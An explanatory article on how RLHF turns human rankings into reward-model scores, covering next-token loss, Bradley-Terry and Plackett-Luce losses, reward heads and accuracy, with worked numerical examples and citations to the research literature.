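# How human rankings become rewards that change a language model's next-token predictions

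## What next-token training does and why people are asked to rank answers

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a very large body of writing. The trained model can write fluent prose on most subjects, but nothing in that training favors a useful answer over a useless one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a family of methods for changing that. People rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt by preference. A second network learns to give answers numerical scores that agree with those rankings. Developers then use the scores to train the language model further, making high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

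Next-token training and reward training both change the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next piece of text, sometimes in different directions. The arithmetic of next-token training is simple enough to follow by hand.

### From logits to the probability of an answer

The unit of text that a model predicts is the token, a word or part of a word. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. The GPT-2 model that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained with human feedback had 50,257. Given the text so far, the network outputs one raw number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be positive or negative and need not add up to anything in particular. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit z and dividing by the total:

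pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 1.79, 1.10 and 0, their exponentials are about 6, 3 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 10, gives probabilities of about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to all three doesn't change the probabilities. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, raising one token's probability lowers the combined probability of the others.

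To write an answer (or "completion"), the model draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text, computes new logits for the longer text, and draws again. The probability of a completion is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the text before it. For example, a three-token answer whose tokens had probabilities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 has probability 0.06. This product becomes very small for answers hundreds of tokens long, so practitioners add the natural logarithms of the probabilities instead. In this example, the sum is −0.51 − 0.69 − 1.61 = −2.81, which is the log-likelihood of the answer.

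### The next-token loss

A training text shows which token came next at every position. The training loss at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the model had given to that token. The loss is 0 if p was 1, 1.20 if p was 0.3, and 4.61 if p was 0.01.

What matters for everything later is how this loss moves the logits. The log-probability of the observed token equals its own logit minus log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Differentiating with respect to each logit gives

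- 1 − p for the observed token,
- −pᵢ for every other token i.

These directions raise the log-likelihood. The gradient of the loss has the opposite signs, but training steps against it, so the logits move in the same directions. Suppose the next token in the text is the second one in the toy vocabulary, which has probability 0.3. The pushes on the three logits are then −0.6, +0.7 and −0.1. A full step of that size would change the probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.32, 0.59 and 0.09. Real steps are far smaller, and they change the network's weights, which produce the logits. A correction at one position therefore also shifts predictions elsewhere.

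The push on the observed token fades as p approaches 1, so the model learns less and less from tokens it already predicts well. Nobody has judged the other tokens wrong, but training pushes them down because softmax makes all tokens share one total probability. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) contrasts this mechanism with reinforcement learning, where a bad choice often draws an explicit penalty. In next-token training, each downward push is proportional to the token's current probability, so training pushes down a plausible synonym for the observed word harder than a nonsense word.

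### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

Developers use this loss twice. In pretraining, the text is an enormous collection, much of it from the internet, and the model learns to continue whatever it finds there, such as articles, arguments and lists of exam questions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the text is a much smaller set of prompts paired with example answers, and the loss is the sum of −log p over the answer's tokens, given the prompt. SFT shows the model what an answer looks like but adds little knowledge. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the whole fine-tuning procedure for its InstructGPT models, including the rewards, used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining, and could be thought of as unlocking abilities that the pretrained model already had.

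The standard loss is not always the best choice for training a pretrained model on example answers. Its push on the observed token is 1 − p, so it pushes hardest on the tokens the model found least likely, whether they are useful or just noise. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a loss of −p, whose push is p(1 − p), a hundred times weaker at p = 0.01. On mathematics, where pretraining had already made the example solutions fairly predictable, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 36.5% on five tests after training with −p, against 22.7% with the standard loss. Keeping the standard loss but ignoring every token with a probability below 0.2 did about as well, at 38.2%, which suggests that the unlikely tokens were causing the problem. The standard loss did better on puzzles of a kind absent from the pretraining data, and the two were level on medical reasoning. The best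 way to make the examples more likely therefore depends on the task, and whether the examples are good is a separate question.

### Likely text and good text

Suppose a model receives the prompt "In one sentence, why is the sky blue?" and, sampled four times, writes these answers:

- A: "Air scatters the blue part of sunlight more than the red, so blue light arrives from all over the sky."
- B: "It has to do with how air scatters sunlight."
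- C: "The sky is blue because it reflects the ocean."
- D: "In one sentence, why is grass green?"

Most people would rank them A, B, C, D. A model that has only been pretrained could easily assign them probabilities in a different order, because many people have written C on the internet and D is how a worksheet would continue.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives three reasons why raising the likelihood of human-written text differs from producing text that people judge to be good. First, the loss does not distinguish serious errors from trivial ones. If the example answer contains "scatters" and the model favored "spreads", the penalty depends only on the probability the model gave to "scatters". The same formula applies when the model favored a false claim over a true one. Second, the loss rewards imitation of every example, so training also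 makes any poor answers in the fine-tuning set more probable.

The third reason is that next-token training on finished examples gives the model no practice at recovering from its own odd choices. During training, it always predicts the next token of a text that a person wrote. When it writes on its own, it has to continue its own earlier tokens, and one odd choice can lead it into text unlike anything in its training data, where its predictions are less reliable.

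For *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), crowdworkers rated responses of widely varying likelihood on a five-point scale. Ratings generally rose with log-likelihood up to about −58, then fell. Extremely likely text tended to be repetitive or nonsensical. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) explains this by proposing that good text has a log-likelihood close to the average for text drawn from the model, because human writing contains a certain amount of surprise and the most probable strings contain too little. These findings concern models that imitate human text. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) points out that the relation may not hold after reward training, which aims only at text that a reward model scores highly.

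### Comparing instead of grading

If likelihood can't measure the quality of an answer, people have to judge it. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers, the people hired to judge the outputs, to give each answer an absolute score, such as a grade from 1 to 10. The labelers had trouble making fine distinctions consistently. The researchers used comparisons between answers instead, which tests on synthetic tasks suggested were almost as useful for training.

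Grades are inconsistent because they depend on each labeler's standard for what a 6 is. One labeler's 6 may be harsher than another's, and the same labeler may grade more harshly later in the day. When a labeler compares answers A and B side by side, the same strictness applies to both, so it doesn't affect which one ranks higher. Ranking is still in use, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes training on rankings as the common approach, with ratings often kept as supplementary data.

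Comparing answers is also easier than writing them. Someone who could not explain the color of the sky in a sentence may still see that answer A is better than answer D. This was a central motive for the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which was meant for tasks where people can recognize the behavior they want but cannot necessarily demonstrate it.

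Comparing several answers at once saves effort because the labeler reads the prompt only once. Ziegler and colleagues had labelers pick the best of four answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine.

The order A, B, C, D does not show how much better the labeler thought A was than B. It also does not show that any answer is correct. If the labeler had seen only C and D, they would have preferred the false claim about the ocean. Lambert stresses this point and adds that models can still learn from comparisons in which every answer is wrong.

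Rankings are also noisy. People often disagree in good faith about which answer is best, and any score learned from their rankings reflects that disagreement. On four-way choices about sentiment and summaries, Ziegler and colleagues, all familiar with the task, agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with the hired labelers less often, 38% of the time for sentiment and 46% for summaries. Ouyang and colleagues report that their labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. This doesn't necessarily show closer agreement than the 60%, because guessing would give 50% if the choices were between two answers.

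### The three-stage procedure

Ouyang and colleagues set out the procedure in the form that became standard:

1. Labelers write example answers to prompts, and SFT trains the pretrained model on them. The InstructGPT team used about 13,000 training prompts at this stage.
2. Labelers rank several model outputs for each prompt, and a reward model, a network that gives a prompt and completion one score, learns to predict their preferences. It does so through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that ties the chance of preferring one item over another to the difference between their scores. This stage used about 33,000 prompts.
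3. The model from the first stage, now called the policy, writes answers to some 31,000 further prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy to earn higher scores. A deduction known as the KL penalty discourages it from drifting far from where it started.

The reward model scores the answers in the third stage so that people don't have to. This idea goes back to work on games and simulated robots. Reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of trial and error, more than anyone could pay people to watch. Christiano and colleagues therefore showed people pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, fitted a reward function to their choices, and used that function to score everything else. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. About an hour of human time was enough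 to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to pretrained language models. They trained a model on 5,000 comparisons to continue text in a requested style, and people preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. Their summarization models, trained on 60,000 comparisons, mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, perhaps because labelers used copying as a quick check for accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues worked more closely with their labelers and got better summaries. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only supervised training. (Parameters are a network's adjustable weights, and their number is the usual measure of its size.) The feedback models' summaries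 were longer, which accounted for part of their advantage, but most of it remained after correcting for length.

InstructGPT applied the method to all kinds of requests that customers sent to OpenAI. Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers chose InstructGPT in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

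However, the comparison with GPT-3 measures the combined effect of all three stages. GPT-3 had only pretraining, and Ouyang and colleagues found that SFT on demonstrations already improved on it substantially, before any rankings were used. Reward training then improved further on the SFT models. The summarization result is cleaner evidence for the value of rankings, because the larger model there had received supervised training on the same task and still lost.

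## Turning a ranking into probabilities and scores

Reward training needs numbers, but the ranking A, B, C, D contains none. The usual way to get them is to assume that each answer has a score, pick a formula that turns scores into the probability of each possible judgment, and look for the scores that make the labelers' actual judgments most probable.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

The standard formula comes from rating players in tournaments. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave it its modern form in 1952. Each item i has a positive strength sᵢ, and its chance of beating item j is its share of their combined strength:

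P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

An item three times as strong as its opponent wins three times out of four. Since a neural network can output negative numbers, practitioners write each strength as exp(r), where the score r can be any number. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(rᵢ) then gives

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. The calculation is the same softmax that turns logits into token probabilities, applied to two answers instead of a whole vocabulary.

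Suppose a trained reward model gives A, B, C and D the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1. The probability that a labeler prefers A to B is then σ(1) = 0.731. For A over C it is σ(2) = 0.881, and for A over D it is σ(3) = 0.953.

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to justify the formula. It assumes that a labeler's impression of each answer is the answer's score plus random noise, and that the labeler prefers the answer with the higher impression. If the noise follows a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, the choices have exactly the Bradley–Terry probabilities. Noise that follows an ordinary bell curve leads to a different formula, the Thurstone–Mosteller model.

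For one comparison, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the labeler's choice:

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

where w is the preferred answer and l the other one. A labeler who prefers A to B produces a loss of 0.313, and one who prefers A to D a loss of 0.049. If someone preferred D to A, the loss would be 3.049. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of the same textbook, points out that maximizing the average log-probability is not the same as maximizing the average probability. With plain probabilities, one confidently wrong prediction could cost at most 1. With logarithms, the cost has no upper limit.

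A training step raises the preferred response's score and lowers the other's, each in proportion to 1 − σ(r_w − r_l). This factor is small when the scores already predict the preference well, so those comparisons have little effect. It corresponds to the 1 − p in the gradient of the next-token loss.

As with logits, only the differences between scores matter, so 7, 6, 5 and 4 fit the ranking exactly as well as 2, 1, 0 and −1. When labelers only compare answers to the same prompt, each prompt's scores can shift by a different amount, so adding 5 to the scores of all the answers about the sky and subtracting 3 from those about tax law would leave the loss unchanged. A score of 2 therefore means nothing by itself, and developers have to choose a zero point before they use the scores as rewards. Multiplying the scores does change the differences, so doubling them all raises the probability of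 A over B from 0.731 to 0.881.

### Three ways to use a ranking of four answers

A labeler who ranks four answers has done more than compare two. Developers have used three losses to learn from such a ranking.

A ranking of K answers implies K(K−1)/2 pairwise preferences, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Ouyang and colleagues applied the Bradley-Terry loss to every pair and averaged the results. In the running example, the scores differ by one point in three pairs (loss 0.313 each), by two points in two pairs (0.127 each), and by three points between A and D (0.049). The average loss is 0.207.

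The pairs from one ranking are not independent evidence, however. When the InstructGPT team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. It learned quirks of the training comparisons that did not carry over to new ones. Each of the K answers to a prompt could appear in as many as K − 1 separate updates. The team fixed this by using all the pairs from a prompt in the same update. The network then had to process each answer only once, and dividing the prompt's loss by its number of pairs kept a prompt with nine answers from counting six times as much as a prompt with four.

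**Using only the top choice.** Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers only for the best of four answers, so their loss is a softmax over the four scores:

loss = −log [exp(r_best) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ)]

With the example scores, A has probability 0.644 of being chosen, and the loss is 0.440. The paper prints this formula without its minus sign. Minimizing the printed version would lower the score of the answer the labeler chose.

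**Using the full ranking.** The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The labeler picks the best of the four answers, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. Each choice is a softmax over the answers still available:

- A from A, B, C, D: 0.644
- B from B, C, D: 0.665
- C from C, D: 0.731

The product, 0.313, is the probability of the whole ranking. If all 24 possible orders were equally likely, each would have a probability of 0.042. The loss is −log 0.313 = 1.161. The formula's first factor is the top-choice probability, and with only two answers the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. According to Lambert, the Starling models, early open models trained with rewards, used a loss of this kind.

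Multiplying the six pair probabilities gives 0.289 instead of 0.313. Six independent comparisons could come out in 64 ways, but only 24 are rankings. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Pair-splitting gives some probability to these impossible results, so statisticians call it a quasi-likelihood.

The three losses also move the scores differently. The table shows the gradient on each score. Training steps against the gradient, so a score with a negative gradient goes up.

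| Loss | Value | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over six pairs | 0.207 | −0.073 | −0.020 | +0.020 | +0.073 |
| Top choice only | 0.440 | −0.356 | +0.237 | +0.087 | +0.032 |
| Full ranking | 1.161 | −0.356 | −0.098 | +0.063 | +0.391 |

Each row adds up to zero because adding the same amount to all four scores doesn't change the loss. In the pair loss, B's win over C cancels its defeat by A, since both gaps are one point. That leaves only its win over D, which contributes 0.119 / 6, or about 0.020. The numbers in the pair-loss row are smaller partly because the loss is an average over six pairs.

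Like the next-token loss, the top-choice loss lowers the score of the most probable alternative the most. In this example that alternative is B, even though the labeler would have ranked it second. The effect can average out over many prompts, because answers like B will sometimes be the best of their four. Training on the full ranking instead raises B's score in this example.

### Which loss learns more from the same rankings

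*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares the full-ranking loss with InstructGPT's pair-splitting and proves that both recover the true scores as the number of rankings n grows, with errors that shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n. With enough data, estimates from the full-ranking loss vary less from one sample of rankings to another, so it needs fewer rankings to reach the same accuracy.

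The proof assumes that people rank answers according to the Plackett–Luce model and that the score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, whereas developers usually train the whole network. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (Han and Xu, 2023) extends the theory to comparisons of unequal size in which some items appear more often than others. It covers all three losses and shows that the scores estimated with each converge on the true scores as the number of items grows. It also describes a trade-off between statistical efficiency and computation.

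It is less clear that the advantage matters in practice. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, had an AI model rank images of a simulated robot arm by how close it was to finishing a task. They then trained reward models on the same kind of rankings with each of the two losses. Across three tasks and rankings of three, four or five images, pair-splitting had the higher average success rate in six of nine matched comparisons. The largest gap favored the full-ranking loss, which reached 26% on pressing a button with rankings of five, compared with 7% for pair-splitting. That difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.405). The researchers ran each setting only five times, so they could easily have missed a modest difference, and the test involved neither human labelers nor text.

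Katkuri and colleagues also summarize a 2025 paper by Lee, Yi and Oh whose results were similarly mixed. In theory, longer rankings can reduce the number of samples needed if the ranked items are informative. But in the paper's experiments, splitting the rankings into pairs performed better and took less computation. Splitting rankings into pairs therefore looks like a reasonable default, even though it wastes some information in theory.

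### Distance comes from disagreement

A single strict ranking gives the order of the answers but not the distances between them. At the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, the average pair loss is 0.207. Doubling these scores lowers the loss to 0.070, and tripling them lowers it to 0.025. Spreading the scores further apart always lowers the loss, so no finite set of scores fits best. The same is true of the other two losses.

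Conflicting judgments limit how far apart the scores spread. If 73 of 100 labelers prefer A to B and 27 prefer B, the best-fitting difference is log(73/27), or about 1. If 95 prefer A, it is about 2.9. The difference between two scores therefore reflects how much labelers disagree, and a one-point difference means that about a quarter of judgments favor the lower-scoring answer.

The example scores are realistic by this measure. If two labelers chose independently with the Bradley-Terry probabilities for scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, they would agree about A and B 61% of the time, about A and D 91% of the time, and 72% of the time on average over the six pairs. That average is close to the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's training labelers. A separate group of labelers who had produced none of the training data agreed 77.3% of the time.

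Under the example scores, two labelers picking the best of four answers would agree 48% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another more often than that (about 60%) and with their hired labelers less often (38% to 46%). If everyone had chosen from the same probabilities, these rates should have been about equal. The hired labelers either chose more randomly or understood the task differently, and the agreement rates alone cannot show which.

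In practice there are rarely 100 votes on the same pair. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts reward training with a public leaderboard where people vote between chatbots. The leaderboard had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 for each model. In reward training, labelers typically compare each answer with another only once, so N answers come with about N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. The gaps between scores must therefore come from a network that gives similar answers similar scores. When labelers disagree about many pairs that resemble A and B, the network learns a small gap for all of them.

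### Ties, stated strength and response time

Developers can also directly collect information about how far apart answers are in quality. The simplest kind is a tie, which shows that a labeler found two answers about equally good. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged labelers to mark ties but dropped those pairs when training the reward model.

Dropping ties can make answers look further apart than they are. Suppose 60 of 100 labelers call A and B a tie, 29 prefer A and 11 prefer B. Without the ties, A wins 29 of 40 comparisons, which gives a score difference of 0.97. Counting each tie as half a win for each answer gives A 59 wins out of 100 and a score difference of 0.36. Other models, such as those of Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970), give ties their own probability. Fang and colleagues cover these models in their survey.

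Labelers can also state how strong their preference is. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin m from the score difference:

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l − m)

The margin is larger when the labeler reports a stronger preference. A margin of 1 cancels the one-point gap between A and B, so the loss rises from 0.313 to 0.693, the same as for a coin flip, and training pushes the two scores further apart. Lambert reports that Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because the improvements had diminished with scale. Asking labelers how strongly they prefer a response also brings back a problem with grades, because one labeler's "much better" may be another's "slightly better".

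People usually decide faster when their preference is strong, so response time could be used in place of a stated strength. Raw times are hard to use because they also depend on how fast the labeler reads and how long the answers are. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) compares response times only within a group of similar judgments, such as those made by one labeler, and uses only their order.

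This method applies the Plackett-Luce formula to comparisons instead of answers. Each comparison's score is the difference between its two answers' scores. The fastest comparison should rank first, and a dummy item with a fixed score of 0 always ranks last, so the ranking is likely only if every difference is positive.

Say that one labeler chose A over D in one second and A over B in four seconds. The differences are 3 and 1. The target ranking is then A-over-D, A-over-B, dummy, and its probability is

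exp(3) / (exp(3) + exp(1) + 1) × exp(1) / (exp(1) + 1) = 0.844 × 0.731 = 0.617

With a single comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry, exp(d) / (exp(d) + 1), where d is the difference between the two responses' scores. Developers can therefore mix comparisons that have response times with comparisons that don't.

On artificial data, ResponseRank needed only 61% to 83% as many comparisons as an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to perform equally well. Shuffling the response times removed this gain, which shows that it came from them. But the times were simulated on the assumption that people respond faster when their preferences are stronger. Kaufmann and colleagues instead measured strength by agreement between annotators in the language experiment and by simulated returns in the control experiment. We don't yet know how well the method works with response times recorded from real labelers.

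### When one score per answer is not enough

Everything so far assumes that one score per answer can account for all the comparisons. Under this assumption, n − 1 independent score differences determine all n(n−1)/2 pair probabilities for n answers. For four answers, three differences determine six probabilities. The probabilities that A is preferred to B and that B is preferred to C therefore determine the probability that A is preferred to C.

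**Cyclic preferences.** No set of scores can reproduce a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, where each option beats one of the others and loses to the other. A group can have cyclic preferences even when each person's ranking is consistent. Suppose a third of labelers rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If labelers compare all three pairs equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives the answers equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair, so a developer who looked only at the scores would wrongly conclude that labelers had no preferences.

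**Groups with different tastes.** Suppose half of labelers prefer answer A to answer B with probability 0.95, and the other half prefer B to A with the same probability. A wins half of the comparisons, so the fitted score difference is 0, as it would be if everyone found the two answers equally good. If the first group makes up 70% of labelers, A wins 68% of comparisons and scores about 0.75 higher than B. The result would be the same if all labelers mildly preferred A, even though the two groups here have strong, opposite preferences.

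Differences of this kind seem to have been small among InstructGPT's labelers. Ouyang and colleagues split the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the groups they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the remaining group with 69.6%. Because the labelers were a screened team of about 40 people, this result is weak evidence about the wider public.

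One remedy is a mixture model, which gives each hidden group of labelers its own set of scores. Fang and colleagues describe such models as appealing in practice but notoriously hard to analyze. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proposes replacing the single score with a probability for each of several ratings. The chance that A beats B is then the chance that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. An answer that people either love or hate can have most of its probability at the two ends of the scale. But the method draws the two ratings independently, so it does not capture whether the people who love A are the ones who hate B.

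**Answers that affect each other's chances.** The Plackett-Luce model also assumes that adding another answer leaves the odds between the existing ones unchanged. Near-duplicates break this assumption. With the example scores, B has a 0.237 chance of being picked as the best of four. If a fifth answer rewords A slightly and also scores 2, B's chance falls to 0.144. Real labelers who prefer B to A would presumably also prefer B to a copy of A, so B's chance should hardly change. Near-duplicates can arise in practice because the answers in a ranking are often samples from one model. Ziegler and colleagues mention that pairs of similar outputs played a large role in their training.

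**Near-certain preferences.** When almost everyone agrees, scores become very sensitive to small changes in preference rates. If A and B each beat D 99% of the time, the model gives A and B equal scores and predicts an even split between them. If A's true win rate against D is 99.9%, the predicted chance that A beats B rises from 50% to 91%. Katkuri and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Xu and Kankanhalli that found this sensitivity in both Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce, and proved that Plackett-Luce rankings are less sensitive.

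Sun and colleagues recommend comparing answers that are fairly close in quality when estimating the distance between their scores. If the true probability that one answer is preferred is 73%, an error of one percentage point changes the fitted score difference by about 0.05. Estimating a true probability of 98% as 99% changes it by 0.7.

### What the fit recovers when the model is wrong

The assumptions will never hold exactly, and *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out what happens when they fail. It first shows that Bradley-Terry holds if and only if each answer can be given one positive number so that, for every pair, the first answer's wins divided by the second's equals the first answer's number divided by the second's.

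The condition always holds if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected answers come independently from two separate sources. The right score for an answer is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the preferred source to its probability under the rejected source. A developer can create two such sources by using one model to write good answers and another to write bad ones. The condition isn't guaranteed to hold when people choose between two samples from the same model.

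If the condition fails, training finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true probabilities in Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much higher the model's average log-loss is than the true probabilities' would be. The average gives more weight to pairs that labelers compared more often, so the scores depend on which comparisons the developer collected as well as on what people prefer.

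The three groups with circular preferences show how much this can matter. When labelers compare all three pairs equally often, A, B and C get equal scores. If nobody compares A with C, the model fits the remaining data perfectly by scoring A 0.69 above B and B 0.69 above C. It then predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, although two-thirds of people prefer C, and the training loss gives no sign of the error.

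Pukdee and colleagues also found that fewer comparisons are needed when chains of comparisons connect the answers well and when preferences are far from an even split, which is called a large margin. Sun and colleagues instead advise comparing answers of similar quality, where preferences are closer to even. The two may conflict partly because a lopsided comparison makes it easy to learn which answer is better but hard to learn by how much.

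### Is the order of the scores enough?

Many of these problems are less serious if, as Sun and colleagues argue, a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. On their view, it doesn't have to predict the exact share of people who prefer A, and any transformation of its scores that preserves the order will do. If a developer generates 20 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, scores such as 2, 1, 0 and −1 work as well as 100, 3, 2 and −50.

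On this view, Bradley-Terry is convenient but not necessary. Sun and colleagues propose a simpler method, in which an ordinary classifier learns to predict, from each answer alone, whether it won its comparison, and the classifier's output serves as the score. They tested both approaches in more than 12,000 runs with six language models and found the classifier to be a workable and more flexible alternative.

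The defense does not help with circular preferences, which have no correct order to recover. It is also weaker when the scores serve as rewards, because reward training raises the average score of the policy's answers. If answers A, B, C and D score 2, 1, 0 and −1, a policy that always writes B averages 1, while one that writes A half the time and D the other half averages 0.5. If A scored 5 instead, the order of the answers would be the same, but the mixture would average 2, more than always writing B.

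A policy that always wrote A would do best under either set of scores. Training seldom produces such a policy, because an update that makes one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of the others, and the KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. The gaps between scores therefore help determine which improvements are worth making.

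## Training a reward model to score answers nobody has ranked

The scores 2, 1, 0 and −1 apply only to four answers about the sky. During reward training, the policy writes new answers to thousands of prompts, and no labeler has ranked these answers. Developers therefore need a network that computes a score from the text alone. They make one by changing the last layer of a language model and training the modified model on the rankings.

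### From a vocabulary of logits to one number

At each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state, which depends on that token and on everything before it. The output layer converts the hidden state into one logit for every token in the vocabulary. To build a reward model, developers remove this layer and attach a much smaller one, the reward head. It multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant:

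r = w · h + b

With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the output layer has about 206 million weights. The reward head has 4,096 weights, plus the constant b. The head's weights start random, while the rest of the network keeps the weights it had as a language model. Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. both started from a model already trained with SFT.

The head could produce a number at every token, but developers normally use only the one at the end-of-text token, because only that token's hidden state depends on the complete answer, including where it stops. Software pads short answers with filler tokens to make all answers in a batch the same length, so the end-of-text token is not always in the last position. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) find it by taking the token just before the first filler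 token.

They also show the head's outputs at other positions. For one summary, the output is −4.87 at the first token, −7.04 at the fifth, −1.83 two tokens before the end, and 0.65 at the end-of-text token. Huang and colleagues found that the earlier outputs were almost always negative, whichever policy wrote the answer and whichever reward model scored it. The training loss uses only the final number, so nothing trains the earlier ones to measure the quality of an unfinished answer, and the change from negative to positive doesn't mean that the summary starts badly and improves. For the same reason, an answer that reaches the length limit without an end-of-text token has no valid score, and developers usually assign it a fixed penalty.

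### How one comparison changes other scores

Rankings of some answers can produce scores for others. Suppose, for example, that hidden states contain only two numbers, both head weights are 1, and b is 0. A fifth answer, E, reads "Air scatters blue sunlight most, so the sky looks blue." No labeler has ranked it, but its hidden state is close to A's.

| Answer | Hidden state | Score before | Score after |
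|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | 2.11 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.97 |
| C | (−1, 1) | 0 | −0.08 |
| D | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1.05 |
| E | (1.8, 0.1) | 1.9 | 1.99 |

The last column shows the result of a single training step on the judgment that A is better than B. With the Bradley-Terry loss and a step size of 0.1, this step adds 0.1 × (1 − σ(1)) × (h_A − h_B) to the head's weights. Since 1 − σ(1) is 0.269 and h_A − h_B is (2, −1), the weights become 1.054 and 0.973.

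The labeler compared only A and B, but all five scores changed. E's score rose almost as much as A's because their hidden states are similar. This is useful if answers with similar hidden states are similarly good. But if E had been a fluent but false answer with the same hidden state, its score would have risen just as much.

Because only differences between scores matter, comparisons cannot train the constant b. Developers set it afterward.

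In real training, the same step also changes the weights inside the network, which changes the hidden states. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, froze a two-billion-parameter network and trained only a head on 400,000 comparisons. The resulting reward model predicted 63.8% of held-out preferences correctly, against 72.1% when training could also change the network. Next-token training had evidently not arranged the hidden states so that a head alone could separate good answers from bad ones as accurately.

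### How many passes through the rankings

Ouyang and colleagues put all the pairs from one ranking into a single update instead of shuffling them with pairs from other rankings, because a network with billions of adjustable weights can memorize its training answers. This considerably improved accuracy on held-out comparisons. For a ranking of nine answers, it also cut the number of network runs from 72, two for each of the 36 pairs, to nine, one for each answer.

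According to Lambert, most developers go through the data only once to avoid overfitting, but that may be too cautious. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, trained reward models under many settings, and eight of the best 18 were trained on the data twice. Several of those eight also worked well when the researchers used them to train a policy.

### Accuracy, data and size

Researchers usually measure a reward model's accuracy as the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. Random guessing would get 50%. InstructGPT's reward models got 72.4% for labelers whose rankings were used in training and 69.6% for other labelers.

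These figures couldn't reach 100%, because labelers disagree with one another. If people chose according to the example scores, a reward model with those scores would match 82% of individual choices, averaged over the six pairs, while two labelers would agree only 72% of the time. A reward model whose accuracy is close to the rate of agreement between labelers, as in InstructGPT, may therefore still be able to improve.

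Reward models become more accurate with more data and more parameters. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven sizes of reward model, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, and doubling the model's size added about 1.8. At that rate, gaining ten points from data alone would take roughly 500 times as many comparisons. Huang and colleagues later repeated the work with openly available models and got 62.8% accuracy with 1 billion parameters, 66.9% with 2.8 billion and 68.9% with 6.9 billion, a gain of about 2.2 points per doubling in size.

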